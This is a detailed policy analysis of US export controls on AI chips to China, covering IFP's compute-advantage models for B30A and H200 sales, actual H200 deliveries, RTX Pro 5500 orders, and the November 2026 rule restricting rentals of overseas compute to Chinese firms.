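The first American controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 the government stopped using link speed as a criterion, which ended sales of the H800 and led Nvidia to design the H20. The limits now use a score called total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, as do those that score above 1,600 and have high performance for their area. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. Epoch AI estimates legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China at roughly one million in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s.

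In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, which stopped its sale. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some chips to approved Chinese buyers if they paid it 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that no regulation had followed and that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter. Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20. In November President Trump decided against selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, but in December he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers.

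The rule implementing this appeared on 15 January 2026. According to Financial Express (2026), it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Exporters had to screen their customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and show that the sales did not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers. The chips also faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States. For every two chips that American customers bought to use at home, exporters could send at most one to China or Macau.

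That cap could keep exports well below the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario. If officials apply it model by model, exporting that many would require sales of six million H200s in the United States. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that operators had installed 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if all of those were H200s in American data centres, the cap would be about 1.8 million, though further American purchases in 2026 would raise it.

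### The Blackwell model

The B30A was to have one processor die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, half of what a B300 has, for about half the price. A buyer could therefore match a B300 cluster by connecting twice as many B30As. IFP calculated that this would require spending twice as much on networking (19% of a typical cluster's cost), about 10% more on servers (71%) and 20% less on electricity (10%). By this calculation, the cluster would cost 24% more overall, which IFP thought Chinese subsidies could easily cover.

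The model covers only chips added during 2026. American companies would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents, including 4.34 million from Nvidia, and Chinese companies 167,000. The Chinese number is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, increased by half to cover other Chinese makers. The United States receives 75% of the American chips that do not go to China, and its partners receive the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is:

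6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

IFP then varied the number of chips reaching China and the elasticity of supply. If supply is elastic, manufacturers make extra chips for China and other customers lose none. If it is inelastic, output is fixed and each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other customers. In the smallest export scenario, China buys 1.13 million B300-equivalents, equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output. That percentage matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. China's own production brings its total to 1.30 million. With elastic supply, the United States still gets 5.17 million, or 4.0 times China's total. With fixed output, it gets 75% of the remaining 5.76 million, which is 4.32 million, or 3.3 times China's total.

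| American chips reaching China | Million B300-equivalents | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggling only, 4% of all output | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all American companies' planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The most permissive case, in the bottom right corner, puts China slightly ahead. It assumes that Chinese firms stockpile AI chips as they stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. It also assumes that Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips, decide to sell them to Chinese companies or set up large data centres in China, and that nobody can raise output. At the reported B30A price of $22,500, China would spend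 about $140 billion in a year, compared with $51 billion in the smallest export scenario. IFP itself calls the case extreme. (Its text gives China's share of planned output in the elastic version as 31%, but the result of 1.6 requires 45%. The 31% is China's share once manufacturers have expanded.)

The 31-fold baseline is the least reliable number in the table because its denominator is very small. It would be 56 with the lower forecast for Huawei and 22 with the higher one. Smuggling at the rate IFP estimates for 2024 would cut it to under 12 even without legal sales. The results with exports vary much less. The elastic 26% case is 4.2 with the lower Huawei forecast and 3.8 with the higher one, because imports then provide most of China's new computing power. Allowing sales is therefore better described as lowering the ratio from about 12 to 4 than from 31 to 4.

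### The Hopper model

IFP's December 2025 report applied the same method to the H200 and gave a baseline of 21 to 49. Both ends of the range describe the same chips, and the difference is in how IFP rates Blackwells. The earlier model used TPP, which gives a B300 credit for its 4-bit speed. Rated at 8 bits, a B300 loses a third of that score, so China's 167,000 units become 250,000 of the new, smaller unit:

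5.17 million ÷ 250,000 ≈ 21

For the top of the range, IFP assumed developers could make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which triples a B300's speed. It applied this speedup to 70% of American computing power, made up of all of Nvidia's chips and about half of Google's. This multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and raises the advantage to about 49 to 1. IFP assumed that Huawei's chips cannot calculate in 4 bits, so they gain nothing. That is true of the 910C but not of the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in 2026, so the top of the range should be somewhat lower.

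Later estimates support the lower figure. Epoch AI now forecasts more chips from both Nvidia and Huawei in 2026. Combining its forecasts with IFP's allowances for other manufacturers and for America's partners again gives the US an advantage of about 21-fold.

In the export scenarios, China spends as much as it would have spent on B30As but gets 70% as much computing power. The 70% comes from comparing the cost of clusters with equal 8-bit speed. On IFP's figures, H200 servers cost about 23% more than B300 servers of the same speed, use about 50% more electricity and need 2.25 times as much networking. With the same weights as before, an H200 cluster costs about 1.45 times as much as a B300 cluster. IFP also assumed that Chinese firms would keep smuggling Blackwells, which they would have no reason to do if they could buy B30As legally.

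IFP reports that unrestricted H200 sales would leave the United States with an advantage over China of between about 1.3 and 4.0 times at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American developers fully exploit 4-bit arithmetic. The table shows each scenario, reconstructed from IFP's stated assumptions, with smuggling at 4% in every row after the first. In the first export row, at 8 bits with elastic supply, China buys 4.34 million × 26% × 70%, or 0.79 million B300-equivalents. Adding 0.25 million made at home and 0.28 million smuggled gives China 1.32 million. Dividing the American total of 5.17 million by this gives an advantage of 3.9 times.

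| Chinese purchases | H200s (million) | 8-bit, elastic | 8-bit, fixed | 4-bit, elastic | 4-bit, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no smuggling | 0 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 49 |
| None, with smuggling | 0 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Spending equal to 26% of Nvidia's output | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Spending equal to 45% of Nvidia's output | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Spending equal to 45% of all American output | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

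The reconstruction matches IFP's range closely except in the last cell, where IFP's figure is 2.1. At 8 bits, the results are nearly the same as for the B30A, so the number of chips sold matters more than their generation. All the export rows imply more H200s than the January 2026 rule would probably allow if its cap applies to each chip model separately.

These ratios compare one year's additions, and the ratio of total stocks would change less. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.4 million H100e and China about 2 million by location, a ratio of seven. Under the scenario with two million H200s and elastic supply, the stocks a year later would be about 27 million and 5.3 million, a ratio of five. With smuggling but no legal sales, the ratio would be about eight.

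The model also compares chips by peak speed, a measure that suits training better than inference. Nvidia advertises a Blackwell system as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP divided that figure by 2 for the use of 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for a network advantage that it thought H200s could match, and by 2.5 for price. This left an advantage of 1.7 times per dollar, within a full range of one to five. Jason Li's later index, which rates a GB300 as equal to eight H200s for agents working with long contexts, points to the upper end of that range. Servers with eight B300s rent for about 1.8 times as much as those with eight H200s, so the advantage per dollar for such work would be a little over four.

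### Would imports replace Huawei's chips?

Supporters of sales argue that Nvidia would win orders that would otherwise go to Huawei, slowing Huawei's growth. IFP's model assumes that imports add to Chinese supply and do not reduce domestic production. This assumption looks sound for 2026, because Huawei's output depends on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and if it lost an order, it could sell the chip to another waiting customer.

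Two TrendForce forecasts give a rough idea of how far Chinese suppliers could make up for a shortage of foreign chips. In December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60% in 2026, with Chinese suppliers taking about half. For every 100 chips sold in 2025, that means about 80 Chinese and 80 foreign chips in 2026. TrendForce's later forecast, made when few H200s were arriving, implies about 82 Chinese chips and 9 foreign ones on the same base, so it has Chinese suppliers replacing almost none of the missing foreign chips. These are forecasts, not deliveries, but they fit with the rise in prices. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, found sellers on the mainland asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about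 three times the price a year earlier.

The assumption also has little effect on the result. Even if sales somehow wiped out all Chinese production in 2026, the American advantage in the smallest B30A scenario with elastic supply would be 4.6 instead of 4.0.

The case for replacement is stronger over a longer period. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei based its expected growth in AI chip revenue on existing orders, while H200 shipments were stalled. Huawei can spend that revenue on new factories, and customers with no alternative to its chips help improve its software. IFP replies that Beijing would protect Huawei's orders anyway, through state purchasing and limits on foreign chips, and that DeepSeek and others already work on Huawei's software whether they want to or not. Beijing's decision in 2026 to keep out a chip that its companies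 badly wanted supports the first point, and if Beijing guarantees Huawei's market, American sales can do little to shrink it.

### Would other buyers go without?

IFP left open whether chips sold to China would leave fewer for other customers, so it gives two results for each level of sales. The difference between them is modest when sales are small, but in the most permissive case it determines which country leads.

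The evidence for 2026 favours the assumption that output is fixed. IFP argued in a later analysis that H200s compete with the leading American chips for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging, and possibly for more than one of these. Suppliers reported that orders for all three far exceeded capacity, and some customers were offering twice the normal price. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected new export restrictions to have no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders for advanced chips. With that backlog, Nvidia can sell elsewhere whatever it does not sell to China.

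When output is fixed, selling an H200 to China takes slightly more computing power from other buyers than China gains. An H200 has one processor die and a B300 has two, made with similar technology. Two H200s therefore use about as much silicon as one B300 but have only 80% of its 8-bit speed and about a quarter of its 4-bit speed. IFP thought Nvidia would be reluctant to make this trade on a large scale, since it probably earns more from a wafer of Blackwell chips, such as the B300, than from a wafer of H200s.

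The United States could lose computing power even if China never used the chips. Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If Nvidia made them in 2026 specifically for China, they used silicon that could have made 300,000 B300s, about 225,000 of which would have gone to American customers. That is roughly 4% of the computing power IFP expected the United States to add that year. The loss is smaller if Nvidia drew on older stock.

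### How many H200s reached China

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast what China would acquire in 2026, whereas IFP had asked what would happen under different policies. He expected about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000, enough to train about six models the size of Grok 4 at once. Legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of that, or roughly 480,000 chips if he compared chips by 8-bit performance and 730,000 if he used TPP. Huawei would provide about 25%, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends illegally manufactured abroad through proxies. He left out rented computing power.

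No chips arrived for months. According to AI Central, a newsletter, the two governments' conditions conflicted, because the American rule required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for operations overseas. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. In July, according to CNA, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its August forecast for the quarter to 25 October.

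Nvidia nevertheless sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in that quarter. Kress disclosed the sum on 17 November and announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping such products to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for the sales, had left the company the week before. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had already been refusing most deliveries. The decision cost Nvidia little, since the sales made up about 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

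The $2.4 billion is too little to be payment for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. It would come to $4,000 per chip, while Epoch AI puts the price of Hopper chips at $22,000–30,000. At those prices, the stockpile is worth $13–18 billion, and the quarter's sales cover only 80,000 to 109,000 H200s. They would cover fewer at the prices buyers in China pay. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites an October university tender at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) per card, although some of that goes to middlemen. The $2.4 billion may include H20s, but even if it were all H20s, at $10,000–13,000 each, it would cover at most 240,000 chips.

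Nvidia probably did not record the other $11–16 billion earlier in the year either. Lutnick's statement covers the period to April, so the revenue would have had to come mainly in the quarter that ended in July. It would have been 11–16% of Nvidia's total revenue in that quarter, just before the company told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China in the next quarter.

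Both figures can be right if they count different chips. The $2.4 billion in revenue is consistent with the number of chips that reached Chinese buyers. One of Reuters' sources said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers. If all ten obtained that many, they would have 100,000 chips, well within the range that the revenue implies. The chips in Hong Kong may be missing from that revenue because Nvidia still owned them, or because it sold them to distributors or server makers and booked the revenue in another country. The stockpile figure is also less reliable because it comes from two anonymous sources, while the revenue comes from Nvidia's report to its investors.

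If about 100,000 H200s arrived, they added 40,000 B300-equivalents at 8 bits, a fifth of what Grunewald expected from legal imports. They would still provide as much peak computing power as 670,000 H20s. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production equals about 350,000 B300-equivalents, far more than the 80,000 he forecast. His total may prove roughly right even though its parts were wrong. Huawei's chips and the H200s together come to 390,000 B300-equivalents without counting smuggled chips, or about 260,000 if rated by TPP, and both figures are within his interval.

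IFP's scenarios were wrong for a different reason. IFP assumed that only Chinese demand would limit sales once Washington allowed them. In October 2025 it expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to shrink if China cared about not falling further behind, and in December it pointed out that Beijing had placed none on the H200. Chinese companies did want the chips, as the price of a server shows, but their government overruled them. Legal deliveries were about 5% of those in IFP's smallest export scenario, so 2026 was much closer to its scenario of a ban with smuggling.

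The chips in Hong Kong could still change that. If Beijing admitted all 600,000, they would add 600,000 H100e, about two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year. Kress's announcement covered new shipments, and it is unclear whether Nvidia or anyone else could deliver the chips already in Hong Kong.

### The orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards

With better chips out of reach, Chinese companies turned to Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card designed for powerful desktop computers that Nvidia can sell in China without special permission. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes orders for more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each. Two sources put total Chinese orders above 6 million. The companies want the cards mainly for inference.

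Chinese buyers will get far fewer cards than they ordered. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5–10% of the quantities they requested. Another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. The company plans to use much of its manufacturing capacity for Rubin. If the 5–10% figure applies to all 6 million cards ordered, Chinese buyers would receive 300,000 to 600,000. Commercial deliveries begin in early 2027, so the orders add nothing to China's computing power in 2026.

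Export limits keep each card's TPP below 4,800, which means fewer than 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or at most 0.3 H100e. The expected deliveries would therefore add at most 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. The entire world supply of 3 million cards would add at most 900,000, about as much as Huawei's 2026 output. At $11,400 a card, buyers pay at least $38,000 per H100e, which is more than Nvidia's usual price for an H200 but much less than H200s cost on the mainland.

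The card is more useful for serving models than its speed suggests. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), it has 84 GB of memory, slightly more than an H100, and as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. A 50 GB model would fit on one card with room left for users' caches. But the card uses GDDR7, the type of memory found in gaming cards, which is slower than high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 5090 moves about 1.8 TB a second. If the new card is similar, it could read the 50 GB model 36 times a second for a single user, compared with 96 times on an H200. Larger models have to be spread over several cards, and Nvidia did not design these cards for the fast links that connect H200s. This makes them a poor choice for training a frontier model, even in large numbers.

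The orders are also an unreliable measure of demand. At the listed price, 6 million cards would cost $68 billion, more than China spends in IFP's smallest export scenario. But buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they request have good reason to request more than they need. In 2025 major Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it was too expensive and hoped Washington would approve something better. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of it, and they could also ban its successor.

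## Computing power rented abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Few H200s have reached China, so Chinese developers do much of their most demanding work on Nvidia chips rented abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting those rentals. ChinaTalk's headline for its analysis of the rule put the delay to China's computing power at six months, but the result depends heavily on enforcement.

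### Why Chinese firms rent abroad, and from whom

In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the ban did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold only their computing power. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

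Chinese firms could not get around the ban by buying chips for their foreign subsidiaries, because such purchases need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed this on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). A rental can therefore involve three companies: one that builds and powers the data centre, a non-Chinese cloud company that owns the chips, and the Chinese developer that uses them. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore that serves ByteDance, had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, according to Mint.

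The US government knew that Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think-tank, suggested in May that the government might have left cloud access open on purpose. Rentals let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and allowed the government to threaten to cut off access later.

Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad avoid the high price of restricted chips at home. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 system priced at about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Renting also gives them access to Blackwell chips in large connected clusters. According to ChinaTalk, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that Blackwell chips were used for six leading models from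 four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them.

Most of the known capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia has good relations with Beijing, a large Chinese-speaking population and a government that welcomes data centres. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He named ByteDance as a top customer of both Oracle and Google.

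ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data on individual sites that Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100e for probably Chinese tenants between January and October 2026. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output works out to only slightly more than that over ten months. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. DayOne owns two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the investment firm Bain Capital, owns the third. Oracle's site on Batam has most of the rest. Epoch infers who the tenants are. It tracks large sites, so smaller rentals elsewhere could make the trade less concentrated than this count suggests.

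Forecasters expected the trade to keep growing. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that the large Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. IFP expected rented computing power to nearly triple in 2027 alone. The forecasts differ less than they seem to, because they use different units and newer chips provide more computing power per watt.

Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before the government acted. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, applied it only to new deals and has not confirmed it. A provider with only Chinese customers would have to sell slightly more than half its capacity to non-Chinese customers, and a company in Singapore said there were too few of these outside the United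 States. But a provider with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 to Chinese firms.

Renting was also becoming more expensive. One source told CNBC that a provider had proposed charging the Chinese developer Moonshot 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Moonshot also discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models.

### What the rule requires

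The rule, which BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists as an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP is the score that export controls already use for single chips, and here BIS adds it up over all the chips involved. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of either:

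12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Because TPP counts 4-bit arithmetic, the limit is only 200–220 B300s, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A cluster of 760 H100s would take about five months to supply the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. At the utilisation in the first section's example, it would need more than two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and about 50 years to match Grok 4's.

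A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting a little from each of many data centres. It would need about 1,600 data centres to replace the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent. The limit also applies to linked data centres taken together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A chatbot service that spreads its users' requests over many small sites would probably exceed the limit, while unrelated services on separate sites might not.

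A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance's subsidiaries count wherever they are. The same test applies to Macau and to the other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader group, which includes companies owned or controlled by people or firms in those places. The difference would matter to a start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its Chinese owners. Data centres have to check ownership as well as headquarters, so some may turn such customers away whichever definition applies.

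The rule covers indirect access, including access through firms that train or supply models for Chinese companies. According to Katten, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre will not say who its customers are. The controls also apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre must get permission before it starts renting such chips to Chinese firms above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

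Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027 and promises case-by-case review. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS holds that the 2023 ban already covered these rentals, so an operator that applies for a licence may be reporting its own past violations.

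The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that an app shows its users. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content or includes an AI model that can. Operators that use the exemption must report to BIS. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, because DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from one customer with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk believes that customer is ByteDance. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains advanced models, and it can use the same chips for both.

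A separate part of the rule requires licences for almost all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Oracle can therefore keep adding chips on Batam without this licence, although the limits on Chinese customers still apply there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a new licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

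The rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. It ends a system that let chip factories and packaging firms self-certify that they could supply Chinese designers. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Tom's Hardware puts China's supply of AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas, so a long halt could reduce that supply considerably. ChinaTalk does not include the effect of such a halt in the six months.

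### How long a delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given level of compute. It counted compute as frontier-usable only if it was in a cluster of more than 2,000 chips. By this measure, clusters rented abroad make up a third of China's frontier-usable compute, or roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a frontier-usable total of about 3.6 million. They make up only a fifth of China's total compute because many of the chips inside China are in smaller clusters.

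Every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops delays China by slightly more than a month, measured at the end of 2028. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to stopping a little over half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk calls this share the rule's effective reach and derives it from three things: how many rentals the rule legally covers, how many of those BIS licenses anyway, and how much leaks through intermediaries. For example, if the rule covered 95% of rented compute, BIS refused licences for 80% of that, and 30% of the refused compute leaked, the effective reach would be:

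0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 53%

If a generous reading of the recommender exemption cut coverage from 95% to 65%, the rule's effective reach would fall to 36% and the delay to about four months. According to ChinaTalk, the rule legally covers nearly all visible rentals of computing power usable for frontier AI, so licensing, the exemption and leakage matter more than the rule's formal scope. Uncertainty about the effective reach explains about half the spread in the model's results.

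A simpler calculation shows what else affects the delay. If China's compute grows at a steady rate, the time it needs to make up a loss is:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share of compute lost)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

IFP's forecast for 2027 implies that China's compute grows about 1.9 times a year. If rented chips make up a third of China's frontier-usable compute and the rule blocks half of them, China loses a sixth of that compute, which would take 3.4 months to make up at that growth rate. The table compares this calculation with a linear extension of ChinaTalk's rate.

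| Rented compute stopped | ChinaTalk's rate | One-third rented, 1.9-fold growth | Half rented, 1.9-fold growth | One-third rented, 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | over 2.5 months | 1.6 months | 2.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | over 5 months | 3.4 months | 5.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 75% | over 7.5 months | 5.4 months | 8.8 months | 8.5 months |
| 100% | over 10 months | 7.6 months | 13 months | 12 months |

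Assuming today's rented share and 1.9-fold growth a year, the delays are about a third shorter than ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk's rate would be consistent with rentals growing to about half of frontier-usable compute by 2028 without the rule, or with China's compute growing by only about 50% a year. IFP's forecast supports the first explanation, because it projects faster growth in rentals than in the rest of China's supply. In either case, part of the six months comes from chips that Chinese firms had not yet rented when the rule took effect.

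The estimate could also be too low. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would take about 20 years to match the training compute of Grok 4, so ChinaTalk's cutoff includes many clusters far too small to train a leading model. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so a higher cutoff would probably raise both the rented share and the delay. The share also rises to nearly 40% if China's total is closer to IFP's 4.6 million H100e than to the 6 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply, assuming half of the chips inside China are still frontier-usable.

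Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from a research firm that follows China's economy, estimates a larger effect from a broader set of measures. In its strict-enforcement scenario, the United States stops unlicensed rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. This raises American compute in 2027 from 6 to 12 times what is available to Chinese firms. Halving China's compute would amount to a delay of about 13 months at 1.9-fold annual growth. In the opposite scenario, the United States lets Chinese firms rent through the large American cloud companies, and the ratio falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to between 3 and 5 by 2030.

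### The first two weeks

Companies and lenders reacted quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that less access to advanced computing power could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could lower its long-term target for expanding data centres, according to The Straits Times. An analyst at Maybank told the newspaper that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia. The same uncertainty led bankers to pause the $480 million loan for ByteDance's Malaysian data centre.

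Builders are also changing their plans. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai company Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase announced four days earlier. Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips, according to a person cited by Mint. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. If American firms took over all 1.2 million H100e, US computing power would grow by only about 4%, while China would, by IFP's estimate, lose about a quarter of its supply.

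Two of the largest losses had causes other than the November rule. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle called off a reported five-year deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. This happened in early November, before the rule. If the chips were B300s, the lease would have added 250,000 H100e, about a fifth of China's rented compute. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, according to a disclosure from the House of Representatives on 19 November. The older rules on Chinese-owned subsidiaries already required these licences.

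Reports about Chinese models are harder to interpret. The developer Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and Reuters reported on the 26th that it was behind schedule. According to Lin, one source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule was only a week old, and existing providers could generally keep serving Zhipu until February. Unless one of them cut it off early, the rule probably had not caused the delay reported by then.

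American action against distillation is another possible cause. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, to train on its models' outputs without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that losing those outputs affects updates to existing models first. Losing rented chips affects the large training runs behind new flagship models, which come later.

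Two weeks is too short to see that second effect. A 90-day training run that began on the day the rule took effect would end on 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing providers. The developer would then need more time to refine and test the model. Models released in early 2027 may therefore have been developed almost entirely with computing power that Chinese firms used before they had to give it up. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. If so, the effect would appear in the second half of 2027.

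The effect should also differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on its Ascend systems. Large companies can also fall back on data centres they own in China, while a start-up such as Moonshot may have to rent from its rivals. Domestic chips cannot fill the gap quickly, because DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the newest ones, according to the Maybank analyst.

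### What enforcement depends on

BIS has very few people to check foreign data centres. In 2025 it had eight export-control officers abroad, only one of them in South-east Asia, according to Mint. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Officers often arrange their visits in advance, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. In December 2025 one officer went to a warehouse in South-east Asia to verify a company's Nvidia servers. American prosecutors allege that the company showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China.

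The large sites in Johor are easy to find, but their customers are harder to identify. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in the smuggling cases, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge in Malaysia. BIS added it and six other South-east Asian companies to its trade blacklist in late November. Malaysia could help. Its trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But people in the industry warn that small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

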